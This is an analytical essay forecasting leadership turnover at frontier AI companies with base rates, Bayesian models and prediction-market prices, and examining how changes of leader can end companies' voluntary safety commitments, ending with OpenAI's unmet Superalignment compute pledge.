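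Closing dates affect some rows more than others. If the count stopped at the end of 2025 for every company, the narrow list would have two exits in 20.6 company-years, a rate of 0.10 instead of 0.09. But xAI would still have had eight of its eleven co-founders, so the record would omit its collapse. The count for Google DeepMind and Meta already stops at the end of 2025. Eleven more months without a change at either would lower the narrow list's exit rate to 0.08, while one change of head at either in that time would raise it to 0.12.

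Chance matters more than any of these choices. If exits occur independently at a constant rate, two exits in 23.3 company-years are consistent with a true rate of 0.01 to 0.31 per company-year (95% interval). For seven exits in 56.7 company-years, the interval is 0.05 to 0.25. Both intervals contain nearly every estimate from the studies of start-ups and listed companies, so the AI record alone can't show whether these companies are more or less turbulent than others.

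Turnover is lower if "the leader" means the person at the top of the whole company, who can usually overrule the head of a laboratory. Altman, Dario Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Sundar Pichai at Alphabet held that position throughout the period counted for each company, except for Altman's five-day absence in 2023. The chance of 23.3 company-years without a lasting change would be about 2% at a rate of 0.17 changes a year, and 31% at a rate of 0.05. This points towards the lower end of the range for founders, though Zuckerberg and Musk have enough votes that their survival is unsurprising, and all five companies were chosen in hindsight for their success.

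## From the records to a forecast

The AI record holds only two or three exits from the top job in 23.3 company-years, too few to support a forecast on their own. The studies of start-ups and listed companies cover far more cases, but few of those companies resemble OpenAI or Anthropic. A forecaster can use both by taking a starting rate from those studies and adjusting it to reflect the AI record.

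### How the two records add up

The calculation starts from the Poisson model, which assumes events happen independently at a constant rate h. The chance of no event in t company-years is then e^(−ht), as in the earlier sums. Nobody knows h, so the forecaster needs a prior, a curve showing how plausible they find each value of h before looking at the AI companies. The usual choice is a gamma curve, proportional to h^(a−1) × e^(−bh), because a and b are easy to interpret as the numbers of events and company-years already seen.

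Suppose the AI companies have n events in T company-years. The chance of that record at a given rate h is proportional to h^n × e^(−hT). Multiplying this by the prior gives h^(a+n−1) × e^(−(b+T)h), which is another gamma curve, with A = a + n total events in B = b + T total company-years. The average rate is A / B. The chance of no event in the next t company-years, averaged over all possible rates, is (B / (B + t))^A.

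The figures in this example are invented. The prior is equivalent to 2 chief executive exits in 20 company-years, and the AI companies have had 3 in 40. Together that makes 5 exits in 60 company-years, or 0.083 per company per year. For one company over three years, the chance of at least one exit is 1 − (60/63)^5 = 22%. Five companies over three years make 15 company-years, so the chance that at least one of them has an exit is 1 − (60/75)^5 = 67%.

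Treating 0.083 as the exact rate would give 71% for the five companies. The formula gives a lower figure because the true rate might be well below 0.083, which would mean a lower risk at all five.

### Choosing the prior

A prior worth only 20 company-years leaves room for the main doubt, which is whether exit rates from ordinary start-ups apply to frontier AI companies at all. Ewens and Marx alone followed more than 13,000 companies, but adding all their company-years would overwhelm the AI record, and a larger sample of ordinary start-ups doesn't make them any more like OpenAI. With 2 events in 20 company-years, 90% of the prior lies between 0.02 and 0.24 exits a year, a range that includes every exit rate calculated from the start-up studies.

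The other priors need more judgement. The prior for forced exits is 1 event in 20 company-years, or 0.05 a year, which falls between the 0.02 for open dismissals at large companies and the 0.13 implied by Wasserman's talk. The prior for governance crises is also 1 in 20, but this is a guess because no study measures them. Carta's departure rate suggests that a large founding team takes about ten years to lose half its members, or roughly 1.4 events in 20 company-years. The prior for any leadership shock is 3 in 20, less than the sum of the others because one episode often involves several kinds of shock.

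The AI record here comes from the narrow list. Where the count was a range, such as 2–3 exits, the calculation uses the midpoint. One row covers the leader of the whole company instead of the head of the laboratory. It counts only lasting changes, and there have been none.

| Event | Prior | AI record | Total | Rate per company-year (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit from the top job | 2 in 20 | 2.5 in 23.3 | 4.5 in 43.3 | 0.10 (0.04–0.20) |
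| Lasting exit at the top of the whole company | 2 in 20 | 0 in 23.3 | 2 in 43.3 | 0.05 (0.01–0.11) |
| Forced exit | 1 in 20 | 1.5 in 23.3 | 2.5 in 43.3 | 0.06 (0.01–0.13) |
| Governance crisis | 1 in 20 | 2 in 23.3 | 3 in 43.3 | 0.07 (0.02–0.15) |
| Loss of most of the founding team | 1.4 in 20 | 1.5 in 14 | 2.9 in 34 | 0.09 (0.02–0.18) |
| Any leadership shock | 3 in 20 | 4.5 in 23.3 | 7.5 in 43.3 | 0.17 (0.08–0.29) |

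### The forecast

The next table turns these totals into the chance of at least one event. For the founding team, the last three columns cover only Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because OpenAI and xAI have already lost most of their founders and Meta's unit never had a founding team.

| Event | One company: 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | At least one of five: 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
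| Exit from the top job | 10% | 26% | 61% | 39% | 74% | 97% |
| Lasting exit at the top of the whole company | 4% | 13% | 34% | 20% | 45% | 78% |
| Forced exit | 6% | 15% | 41% | 24% | 52% | 85% |
| Governance crisis | 7% | 18% | 46% | 28% | 59% | 90% |
| Loss of most of the founding team | 8% | 22% | 53% | 15% (of two) | 38% (of two) | 74% (of two) |
| Any leadership shock | 16% | 39% | 79% | 56% | 89% | over 99% |

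Each leader of a whole company has about a two-in-three chance of lasting ten years, but the chance that all five do is only 22%. That is much higher than the 2% in the earlier example of five leaders signing a pledge, partly because the rate is lower here and partly because it is uncertain. If the rate were known to be exactly 0.046, the chance that all five last would be 10%.

The 90% ranges matter as much as the central figures. For exits from the top job, the range is 0.04 to 0.20 a year, which means an 11% to 44% chance of an exit at one company within three years. The chance of a lasting exit at the top of the whole company within ten years ranges from 8% to 67%.

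The figures for whole companies are probably a little low, because the narrow list was chosen in hindsight. If one lasting exit is missing for that reason, the ten-year chance rises from 34% to 46%.

### How far the answer depends on the choices

The following table repeats the calculation for exits from the top job, changing one choice at a time.

| Version | Rate | One company, 3 years | One company, 10 years | At least one of five, 3 years |
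|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.10 | 26% | 61% | 74% |
| Low prior (1 in 20) | 0.08 | 21% | 52% | 65% |
| High prior (3.4 in 20) | 0.14 | 33% | 71% | 83% |
| Wide list | 0.12 | 31% | 69% | 82% |
| Wide list without hiring deals | 0.08 | 22% | 55% | 69% |
| Only exits that lasted | 0.08 | 21% | 52% | 65% |
| Only lasting exits at the top of the whole company | 0.05 | 13% | 34% | 45% |

The low and high priors are 0.05 and 0.17 exits a year, the ends of the range suggested for founders. Switching between them changes the three-year chance by 12 percentage points. Doubling the weight of the main prior to 4 events in 40 company-years barely changes it, because the prior and the AI record both give about 0.10 exits a year.

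The definition of "leader" makes the largest difference to the forecast. The three-year risk is twice as high for the head of the laboratory as for the head of the whole company. Either definition is valid, but a forecast that doesn't specify which one it uses could be off by a factor of two, even without other errors.

Of these estimates, the one for governance crises depends most on a single company, because both crises happened at OpenAI. Without OpenAI, the total falls from 3 events in 43.3 company-years to 1 in 37.4, and that one comes entirely from the prior. The chance of a crisis within three years drops from 18% to 7%. For OpenAI, 18% is reasonable because the company has a history of such fights and an unusual structure. For Google DeepMind, 7% is closer.

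### Why leaders may fall together

The Poisson model assumes that trouble at one company doesn't change the chance of trouble at another, which is doubtful for companies that share investors, suppliers and regulators. A fall in AI share prices would make it harder for every laboratory to raise money. Lawyers who win a case against one developer can bring similar claims against the others, and a lawsuit can expose private messages that damage several people. A government that decides AI leaders are a security risk will probably examine more than one of them.

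The wide list already contains a cluster of three hiring deals made within six months in 2024. The first deal probably served as a model for the other two. Treating the three as one event would lower the wide list's combined exit rate from 0.12 to 0.10.

A simple example shows what clustering does to a forecast. Suppose one year in five is bad, and in a bad year each of five leaders has a 30% chance of leaving. In other years the chance is 5%. The average is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, so over many years the number of exits is the same as if the risk were always 10%. But the exits are distributed differently:

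| In one year | Steady 10% risk | Same average, with bad years |
|---|---|---|
| No leader leaves | 59% | 65% |
| At least one leaves | 41% | 35% |
| Three or more leave | 0.9% | 3.4% |

Clustering therefore makes the forecast's "at least one of five" figures somewhat too high, and makes a year in which most of the industry changes leaders about four times as likely. The second effect is more worrying for a safety commitment that several companies made jointly. A pledge can survive one signatory's change of leader if the others keep to it, but three changes in a year might end it.

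### Adjusting for age, listing and votes

The forecast gives every company the same rate, although Kaplan and colleagues found that chief executives left about three times as fast after a listing as before it. OpenAI aims to list in 2027, according to Parekh. If it lists at the end of that year and follows the same pattern, with 0.06 exits in the first year and 0.18 in each of the next two, the chance of at least one exit in three years is 1 − e^(−0.42) = 34%, compared with 26% at a constant rate of 0.10 a year. A later listing would lower the 34% figure.

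Anthropic has already listed, so the same pattern would put its chance of an exit within three years at 42%. Its founders also hold a share that carries a majority of votes on most matters, which should reduce the risk, though the evidence that votes keep founders in the job is weak. Under the most optimistic estimate of the effect of founder control, the rate would be 0.05 a year and the three-year chance 14%. A figure near the low end of this range is justified for SpaceX, because almost nobody can dismiss Musk.

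These adjustments matter for a forecast about a named company but much less for one about the group. If exits are independent, the chance that none of five companies has one depends only on the sum of their rates, so moving risk from SpaceX to OpenAI doesn't change that chance.

### What traders expected

Prediction markets offer a check on these figures. A market sells contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents corresponds roughly to a 20% chance. Traders use real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, and play money on Manifold.

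Polymarket opened a contract in November 2025 on which technology chief executives would leave before 2027. Polymarket's *Which CEOs will be out before 2027?* (2025) counts leaving "for any length of time", so Altman's five days out of office in 2023 would have qualified. An announced departure also counts, even before it takes effect. Accrue's *Which CEOs will be out before 2027* lists Tim Cook's contract as settled by 6 June 2026, although he was not due to step down as Apple's chief executive until September.

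Traders thought Altman's position was shaky that spring. Orrery's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before 2027?* listed the market price of his exit at 21% on 25 April, down 6.5 points in a week. Polymarket's German page, *Welche CEOs werden vor 2027 ausscheiden?*, listed it at 20% on 14 May, compared with 3% for Google's Sundar Pichai. Solflare's *Sam Altman replaced as OpenAI CEO this year?* listed 16% on 8 June for Kalshi's version, which also counts the appointment of an interim chief executive.

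The play-money price in Manifold's *7. Sam Altman will step aside as CEO of OpenAI* was lower, at 13% in March. That contract is based on a list of predictions by the *Forbes* writer Rob Toews, and it pays out according to his own judgment of whether he was right.

The last column below shows what a steady rate of 0.10 exits a year would imply for the time left until 31 December.

| Date in 2026 | Market | Leader | Price of an exit | Traded so far | At 0.10 a year |
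|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Manifold | Altman | 13% | Play money | 7.4% |
| 25 April | Polymarket, in Orrery | Altman | 21% | about $77,000 | 6.6% |
| 14 May | Polymarket | Altman | 20% | $84,344 | 6.1% |
| 14 May | Polymarket | Pichai | 3% | $36,953 | 6.1% |
| 6 June | Polymarket, in Accrue | Altman | 14.5% | about $86,000 | 5.5% |
| 6 June | Polymarket, in Accrue | Pichai | 7.2% | about $37,000 | 5.5% |
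| 8 June | Kalshi, in Solflare | Altman | 16% | Not listed | 5.5% |
| 15 August | Polymarket | Altman | 8% | $94,938 | 3.7% |
| 15 August | Polymarket | Pichai | 7% | $40,980 | 3.7% |

The prices for Altman were two to three times the base rate. They fell over the summer, in large part because less time was left. If traders had kept the same view of his yearly risk as in mid-May, the price would still have dropped to about 12% by mid-August. The rest of the decline may reflect OpenAI's victory over Musk in court.

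The analyst Jordi Visser of 22V Research was far more confident than the traders that Altman would leave. He said on a podcast that he would be "shocked" if Altman were still running OpenAI in a year, as Liverance reported in *I'd Be Shocked If Within a Year Sam Altman Is Still Running* (2026) on 18 June. Kalshi's price ten days earlier works out to about a 27% chance of a departure over a full year. Visser's deadline is June 2027. Altman was still in the job at the end of November 2026, but one outcome can't show whether 21% or 7% was the better forecast in April.

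### Why prices and base rates differ

Traders know things that a base rate averaged over many quiet years leaves out. In April 2026, for example, they knew that Altman was about to face a trial over his honesty.

On 9 November 2026, the day after Nvidia announced its investigation of Jensen Huang, Polymarket traders put the chance of an announced exit by the end of the year at 16%, with about $305,000 traded (Grigera Naón, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now*, 2026). A base rate of 0.10 a year would have given 1.4% for those seven weeks. Huang resigned three days later, so both estimates were too low, but the traders' was much closer.

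Kalshi's prices that day also suggest that traders expected the risk of Huang leaving to fall after 2027. The prices implied a 52% chance that he would leave before January 2028 and a 54% chance that he would leave before January 2029. If he was still in the job at the start of 2028, his chance of leaving that year was therefore only about 4% (0.02 / 0.48), much like that of any secure founder.

Traders did worse at predicting Huang's return. On the evening of 22 November, traders on Polymarket gave him about an 11% chance of being Nvidia's next chief executive, just behind the company insider Ian Buck at 13%, according to Grigera Naón's *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11% on Sunday* (2026). The board reinstated him the next morning. More than $11 million had been traded on that contract, over a hundred times the total for the contract on Altman, but the heavy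 trading did not make up for the secrecy of the board's talks.

Something similar had happened in 2023. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023) reported on 21 November that the market odds of Altman's return had risen from 10% to 55% in a day, and OpenAI took him back the next day. In both cases the board had named an interim chief executive and begun looking for a permanent one, and traders seem to have expected the change to last. Two cases are weak evidence, but a forecaster should probably give a popular ousted founder more than a 10% chance of coming back.

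Thin trading is another reason for the difference. The contract on Altman's departure had attracted only 364 traders by 27 April, according to Struct's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before 2027?*. On 25 April, Orrery showed $53 of trading in the previous 24 hours and warned that small orders could move the price.

In a market that small, prices for unlikely events can stay too high for months because nobody has much reason to correct them. In August, when the price implied an 8% chance of Altman leaving, an investor who thought the true chance was 4% could have bet against his exit for 92 cents and expected a profit of 4 cents after four and a half months. That return is decent, but an investor who staked more than a few thousand dollars would probably have moved the price and lost the advantage.

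Play money makes this worse. On 13 September 2025, Manifold's markets put the chance that each of five Anthropic founders would keep their post until 1 November at between 88% (Jack Clark) and 97% (Dario Amodei). If the five decisions were independent, that implied a 69% chance that all five would stay. Carta's departure rate for founders implied about 95%. All five were still at Anthropic more than a year later.

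People with inside information can instead push prices towards the truth. Kalshi's rules forbid them to trade, but the ban is hard to enforce. In May 2026, Fortune reported that a Google engineer faced federal charges for allegedly using his employer's confidential data to make $1.2 million on Polymarket. A sudden price move in a thinly traded contract on a chief executive might therefore come from one large, careless order or from a well-informed director's trade, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

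Market prices are most useful for the next few months, when news matters most, and have little effect on a long forecast. If a forecaster raised Altman's risk of exit to 15% for the first year and used a rate of 0.10 a year afterwards, the three-year chance of an exit would rise from 26% to 30%, and the ten-year chance only from 63% to 65%.

### Are these companies too unusual to forecast?

The best objection to forecasting from these records is that frontier AI companies don't belong to any reference class. No start-up in the older studies was worth hundreds of billions of dollars before it listed, answered to a charity, or had a president lobbying over who ran its main supplier. The technology may also change what a chief executive does. And past records can't provide a rate for events that have never happened, such as a government taking over a laboratory and replacing its managers. On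 this view, a figure like 26% is a guess that looks more precise than it is.

Much of this objection is right, and it is a good reason to distrust the narrower differences in the tables. The estimates are too imprecise to support a decision that depends on whether the three-year chance is 22% or 26%. But the rate could be too low or too high. Government pressure and huge offers from rivals could make exits more common than in the past, while founders' votes and directors' fear of a collapsing share price could make them rarer.

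One way to account for the objection is to give all the evidence in the model less weight. Suppose a sceptic gives both the older studies and the AI record so far only a quarter of their original weight. The total shrinks from 4.5 exits in 43.3 company-years to about 1.1 in 10.8. The average rate is unchanged, but its 90% range widens from 0.04–0.20 to 0.01–0.30. Over ten years, the central estimate of the chance of an exit at one company falls from 61% to 52%, with a range of 7% to 95%.

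That range is too wide to predict much about any one leader, but anyone relying on a long promise still has to assume a figure within it, if only implicitly. A regulator that accepts a ten-year commitment because it trusts the signatory is assuming that person will probably stay that long, and even in the sceptic's version the chance of that is only about 50%.

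## How a change of leader can end a company's promise

Unless a law or contract makes a safety commitment binding, it lasts only as long as the company's leaders want to keep it. When a chief executive leaves, the commitment initially stays in place, with the same published text and the same staff to carry it out. But the new leader usually has less reason to keep it than the person who made it.

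A new leader didn't make the company's earlier promises and can dismiss them as a predecessor's mistake, whereas a leader who drops their own promise has to explain what changed. The successor may also owe the job to different people. Investors who bring in a chief executive to raise revenue before a stock-market listing will judge that person on revenue, regardless of what the previous chief executive said about testing models.

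A successor may also lose less reputation by dropping the promise. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models governments that punish a particular leader rather than the whole country. If a leader cheats, other governments refuse to cooperate until that leader leaves office, then start afresh with the next one. This gives citizens a reason to remove a cheating leader, as long as doing so isn't too difficult. A company's board could likewise win back trust by dismissing a chief executive who broke a promise, but the company could still keep whatever it gained by breaking it.

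### New owners and old promises

Companies leave many of their promises to staff and suppliers unwritten. An employee may spend years learning skills that are useful only at one company because she understands that it will keep her on and reward her later. Once she has learned them, the company can make money by breaking its promise. Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, called these unwritten promises implicit contracts and asked why companies keep them at all.

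They answered that shareholders gain from being trusted, so they appoint managers who keep their word and make those managers hard to remove. Someone who has spent 20 or 30 years at a company, with the help of its staff, is a good candidate. Such managers keep their promises even if doing so later becomes expensive. But a bidder can buy the company against the managers' wishes, replace them and break the promises. The bidder made no promises to the staff and profits from the savings.

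Shleifer and Summers's main example was Carl Icahn's takeover of the airline TWA in 1985. Icahn cut pilots' pay by about 30% and machinists' by 15%, and replaced many flight attendants with cheaper recruits. They estimated that staff lost at least $200 million a year, worth about $800 million in total. In return, staff received profit rights and shares worth less than $200 million, which left a net loss of at least $600 million. Icahn had paid $300–400 million more than the market price for the company, so the money he took from staff was at least one and a half times that premium.

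Shleifer and Summers admitted that TWA didn't fit their theory well. The old managers got on badly with the unions and seem to have resisted Icahn mainly to keep their own jobs. The case is good evidence of how much a new owner can gain by dropping old arrangements, but poor evidence that the previous managers protected them out of loyalty.

Two economists raised other doubts in comments published with the chapter. Bengt Holmstrom asked why shareholders would need a raider if they choose the managers, since they could replace the managers themselves and keep all the savings. He accepted that a raider might lose no reputation "because he never made any promise", but didn't think this was the main reason for takeovers. He thought managers who had given in to unions for years wouldn't be believed if they suddenly bargained hard, whereas a raider arrived with a reputation for toughness.

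Oliver Williamson thought that managers in protected industries had paid high wages to avoid conflict with workers, and that new competition then made those wages too expensive. On this account, competition had already endangered the promise before the new leader arrived. Similarly, if a new chief executive drops a safety commitment during a funding crisis, the old one might have dropped it a few months later. Blaming every such loss on the change of leader would overstate the harm that upheaval does.

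Shleifer and Summers also pointed out that this kind of trust works only while managers are secure in their jobs. Staff who expect a takeover will put little trust in promises from managers who may soon be gone. This is an argument for founder control at AI companies, because founders whom nobody can remove can make more credible long-term promises. But the argument depends on the founders being trustworthy, and founder control offers no protection if they change their minds.

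### When a company's name can hold a promise

People trust many companies without knowing who runs them. The economist David Kreps explained how this can work in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990). In the basic problem, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller, who can then honour or abuse that trust. A seller who expects to deal with buyers for decades behaves well to keep their custom, but one who is about to retire lacks that incentive.

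In Kreps's model, a company's reputation belongs to its name rather than to the person who runs it. An owner buys the name for a price p, trades under it for a while and sells it to the next owner for the same price. If the owner abuses customers' trust, nobody will buy the name. Even an owner who is about to leave therefore has a reason to behave well, as long as p is greater than the one-time gain from cheating. A chief executive who owns shares is in a similar position, because the share price partly reflects how much people will trust the company after the executive leaves. Bar-Isaac (2004) made a related argument that people in partnerships work for their own reputation when they are young and for the firm's when they are old, because by then they hope to sell their stake to younger colleagues.

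The incentive to be honest is weaker if outsiders might not notice the cheating. If they discover it with probability r, the owner expects to lose r × p, and honesty pays only when r × p is more than the gain, G. Suppose a company's name is worth $10 billion (p) and skipping a safety test would save $500 million (G). Honesty pays if the chance of discovery is above 5%. If skipping the test would let the company release a much better model before its rivals and earn an extra $12 billion, honesty doesn't pay even if discovery is certain.

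Safety commitments are a hard case for this theory. A promise to hold back a dangerous model may come up only once in ten years, so a new leader may go years without showing whether they would keep it. Outsiders also can't easily see how thoroughly a laboratory tests its models. Even OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out which changes to GPT-4 a safety committee had approved. And the gain from being first with a much more capable model could be very large.

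Another difficulty is that the seller in Kreps's model cheats its own buyers. An AI company's customers may not mind if it drops a safety test, particularly if they get a better product sooner, and most of the people at risk aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Researchers who joined because of the promise may be more like Kreps's buyers, since they can leave and are expensive to replace.

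A company's good name is also little evidence that its new owner is honest. In Steven Tadelis's model of a market for company names, which *Tadelis (2001)* summarises, there is no outcome in which only honest sellers buy good names, because dishonest ones want them too. Companies may be more willing to cheat if they know they can repair their reputations. Rietz, one of the researchers interviewed in Business Record's *University Research*, found that "having an opportunity to reform a reputation increases the chances you'd cheat". The problem was worse when the owner also managed the company, which is close to the position of a founder with most of the votes.

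### How much policy depends on the leader

Shleifer and Summers expected policy to change with the people in charge, while in Kreps's theory policy can stay the same. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tested how much individual managers matter by following them from one company to another. If companies tend to borrow heavily wherever a manager works, the habit is probably his. Bertrand and Schoar found that differences between managers explained a significant part of the variation in companies' investment, financing and organisation.

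But boards choose their managers, and a board that wants to borrow more may hire someone known for borrowing. The new policy is then as much the board's as the manager's. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) therefore separates departures unrelated to the company's policies, such as deaths, from all others. Policies changed no more than usual after the unrelated departures, but they changed a good deal after the others, especially where the board probably had more candidates to choose from.

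If the same is true of safety commitments, a company is more likely to keep its promise after a founder dies suddenly than after owners dismiss a leader because they want a change of direction. The new leader's views still matter after a dismissal, but mainly because the owners picked someone who held them.

A company's voluntary good works may depend more on its leader than its borrowing does. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022) estimated in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* that chief executives account for about 30% of the variation in American companies' social responsibility scores, which cover areas such as pollution, community projects and the treatment of staff. The figure was about the same when they looked only at leadership changes unrelated to the company's performance. Like these activities, a safety commitment goes beyond what the law requires.

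The method Wernicke and colleagues used tends to give high figures, though. Suppose a company scores 5 under its first chief executive, 10 under the second and 12 under the third. Older methods would compare the second leader with the average of all three, which is 9, and credit her with 1 point. Wernicke and colleagues would compare her with her predecessor and credit her with 5. This seems fairer to her, but it also credits her with improvements that would have happened under anyone.

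Leaders may matter even more at AI companies. Dessein and Santos's *Managerial Style and Attention* uses a theoretical model to show that small differences in managers' expertise can produce very different companies when the environment is complex, because managers concentrate on what they know best. A chief executive who came up through sales might spend less time on safety than one who used to run a research team.

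### Treaties that outlive governments

Countries have far more experience than AI companies of keeping promises across changes of leader. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) studied whether countries in two-member alliances from 1919 to 2001 were more likely to leave before the agreed end date after a new leader came to power with the support of different groups in society from the last one. Such a change made early exit more likely in countries that weren't democracies but had no effect in democracies, even though democracies change their leaders more often.

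*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) found much the same for votes at the United Nations and for economic sanctions. Leeds and Mattes argue that the way democracies select leaders and make policy gives a new leader less reason and fewer chances to change policy. Trade was an exception, since leaders with new supporters were more likely to change policy in both democracies and non-democracies.

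A company whose founder holds most of the votes is more like an autocracy than a democracy, because a successor with the same votes would face few checks. A company that needs an independent board's consent to drop a commitment is a little more like a democracy. The comparison is loose, since even a company with a strong board has no parliament, courts or opposition party of its own.

Tracking who supports a leader is more useful than tracking only who the leader is. Altman returned to the same job at OpenAI in 2023, but three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, which changed who could hold him to a promise.

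Leaders also abandon commitments they made themselves. *Paths towards coalition defection*, a study of democracies that withdrew from the Iraq war, found that the leader who had sent the troops often brought them home. A change of leader led to early withdrawal only when the new leader was on the left and no election was coming up.

Losing a founder may be more disruptive than losing another leader. Blair, Horowitz and Potter (2022) found in *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown* that alliances between militant groups were more likely to end after one of the groups lost its leader, particularly if that leader was the founder. This was partly because the loss left the group less able to function. Similarly, a company could fail to keep a safety commitment without anyone deciding to drop it, if the people who knew how to carry it out left with the founder.

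### Social and environmental performance after a new chief executive

The closest business evidence comes from ESG scores, which rate companies from 0 to 100 on their environmental, social and governance record. Cambrea, Quarato and colleagues, in *Driving ESG performance*, studied 148 changes of chief executive among 227 European listed companies between 2010 and 2021. Scores were only about 1.2 points higher after a change than before it, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The score for reducing emissions didn't clearly change. *Steering sustainability* (2025), a student thesis covering 5,390 company-years, found no systematic effect of a change of chief executive on ESG scores.

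These results are reassuring, but less so than they look. Cambrea and colleagues left out the most turbulent cases, which were companies that changed leader more than once and those where the new chief executive lasted less than three years. The average score also wouldn't move if a third of new leaders weakened their company's promises and another third strengthened them by as much. And a score measures a company's general record, which can improve in the same year that the company drops its most important pledge.

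None of these researchers counted how many individual pledges ended after a change of leader, so any figure is a judgement. Fee and colleagues' results suggest the figure should be low for deaths and ordinary retirements, and higher when owners replace a leader to change policy.

### A simple model of how long a promise lasts

The people who made a commitment may weaken or drop it while they are still in charge, or a leadership shock may end it. Let d be the yearly rate of revision under the same leader, s the yearly rate of shocks, and q the chance that a shock ends the commitment. The commitment is then lost at a rate of d + sq a year, and the chance that it survives T years is e^(−(d + sq)T).

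The main example uses s = 0.08, which lies between the forecast's rates for lasting exits at the top of the whole company and for exits from the top job, and assumes q = 0.4. Shocks then end the commitment at a rate of 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.032 a year. If leaders who stay often revise their promises (d = 0.15), the commitment's chance of lasting five years is e^(−(0.15 + 0.032) × 5) = 40%, compared with 47% without shocks. If they rarely revise them (d = 0.03), the chance is 73%, compared with 86% without shocks.

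| Revision rate (d) | Shock rate (s) | Chance a shock ends it (q) | Survives five years | Without shocks | Share of losses due to shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 40% | 47% | 18% |
| 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 45% | 47% | 5% |
| 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.4 | 34% | 47% | 31% |
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 73% | 86% | 52% |
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 83% | 86% | 21% |
| 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.4 | 61% | 86% | 69% |

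Upheaval does the most damage to promises that would otherwise have lasted. In the main example, shocks reduce the five-year chance of survival by about 15% whatever the value of d, so a promise with an 86% chance loses more percentage points than one with a 47% chance. The difference grows with time. Over ten years, shocks lower the firmer promise's chance by 20 percentage points (from 74% to 54%) and the weaker one's by only 6 (from 22% to 16%).

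The best way to protect a promise therefore depends on d, the yearly rate of revision. When d is 0.15, the promise has a 40% chance of lasting five years. Preventing every leadership shock would raise that to 47%, while halving d would raise it to 59%. When d is 0.03, the chance starts at 73%, and preventing every shock would raise it to 86%, while halving d would raise it to 79%. Shocks and revisions are equally likely to end the promise when d equals s × q, which here is 0.032, or about one revision every 31 years.

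Measuring d requires a rule about which revisions count. The Society for Corporate Governance's *Climate targets face new pressures* (2026) describes a report recommending that companies say whether a changed climate target is a technical recalibration, a response to what is feasible, or a reduction in ambition. A laboratory that replaces an outdated test with a better one hasn't weakened its commitment, so that revision shouldn't count towards d. But a company can easily describe a reduction in ambition as a technical recalibration or a response to what is feasible.

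A single q also averages over large differences between shocks. Suppose voluntary exits happen at a rate of 0.05 a year and end the commitment 20% of the time, while forced exits happen at 0.03 a year and end it 70% of the time. The combined rate of loss is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 0.7 = 0.031 a year, almost the same as before, but forced exits cause two-thirds of it. A forecaster who knew that a company's leader was about to retire on good terms should use 20% for q.

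### Fear of dismissal, and changes for the better

The formula counts a shock only when it happens, but the risk of one can already change how a leader behaves. In *CEO turnover risk and firm environmental performance*, Cornelli, Erdem and Zakrajšek (2024) studied this at 957 American companies from 2002 to 2019. They estimated each chief executive's risk of dismissal from share returns, volatility, age and other factors. The average risk was about 2% a year. A risk 3 percentage points higher was associated with an environmental score about 1.1 points lower out of 100 and an environmental innovation score 1.5 points lower. They attributed this to leaders focusing on short-term results.

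Paying executives to meet social and environmental targets made little difference. The same rise in risk was associated with a fall of 1.2 points at companies with such pay clauses and 1.1 points at those without.

The effect is small, and fear of dismissal may not explain all of it, because a company in trouble may cut its environmental spending and also be more likely to dismiss its leader. When Cornelli and colleagues compared each company with its own record over time, the estimate shrank by about two-fifths. But if fear causes even part of the effect, the risk of dismissal raises d in years when nobody leaves, and the "without shocks" column understates how long promises would last if leaders felt secure.

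Who can dismiss the leader matters too. Most of the chief executives in that study answered to shareholders who wanted higher returns. At a company whose board takes a safety commitment seriously, fear of dismissal could lower d, because the leader could be dismissed for breaking the commitment.

A leader's job security doesn't guarantee good conduct either. *Carbon Consciousness* found that companies were generally less committed to cutting carbon emissions when their chief executives owned more shares, though commitment was strongest at a moderate stake of 5–10%. In the main example, making a founder impossible to remove would do more harm than good if it raised the rate of revision by more than 0.032 a year, even if it prevented every shock.

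The model also leaves out shocks that strengthen a commitment. A new leader may believe in it more than the last one did, or may want to win back trust after a scandal. Cambrea and colleagues found larger improvements in ESG scores when the new chief executive was further from retirement, which fits Kreps's idea that people look after a reputation they expect to benefit from.

Such a change could outweigh a high risk that the new leader drops the promise at once. Suppose a company with d = 0.15 replaces its leader today. The successor has a 40% chance of dropping the promise immediately, but if they keep it, they take it seriously enough to lower d to 0.03. The promise's chance of surviving five years is then 0.6 × 73% = 44%, slightly better than the 40% without the change of leader. If d had been 0.03 all along, the same change of leader would cut the chance from 73% to 44%.

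## What has happened to AI companies' safety commitments

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute means the chips and machine time used for AI research). Four months later the board dismissed Sam Altman and then reinstated him, and six months after that OpenAI disbanded the team. This is the clearest case of an AI company's safety commitment ending after a leadership shock, though the shock explains only part of what went wrong.

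### OpenAI's promise of computing power

The half-dozen people interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) all said the team never got close to 20%. It received a share of the ordinary computing budget, which managers reset every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for extra chips between resets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was one of the people who made the decisions. The newsletter Tech Brew, citing a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

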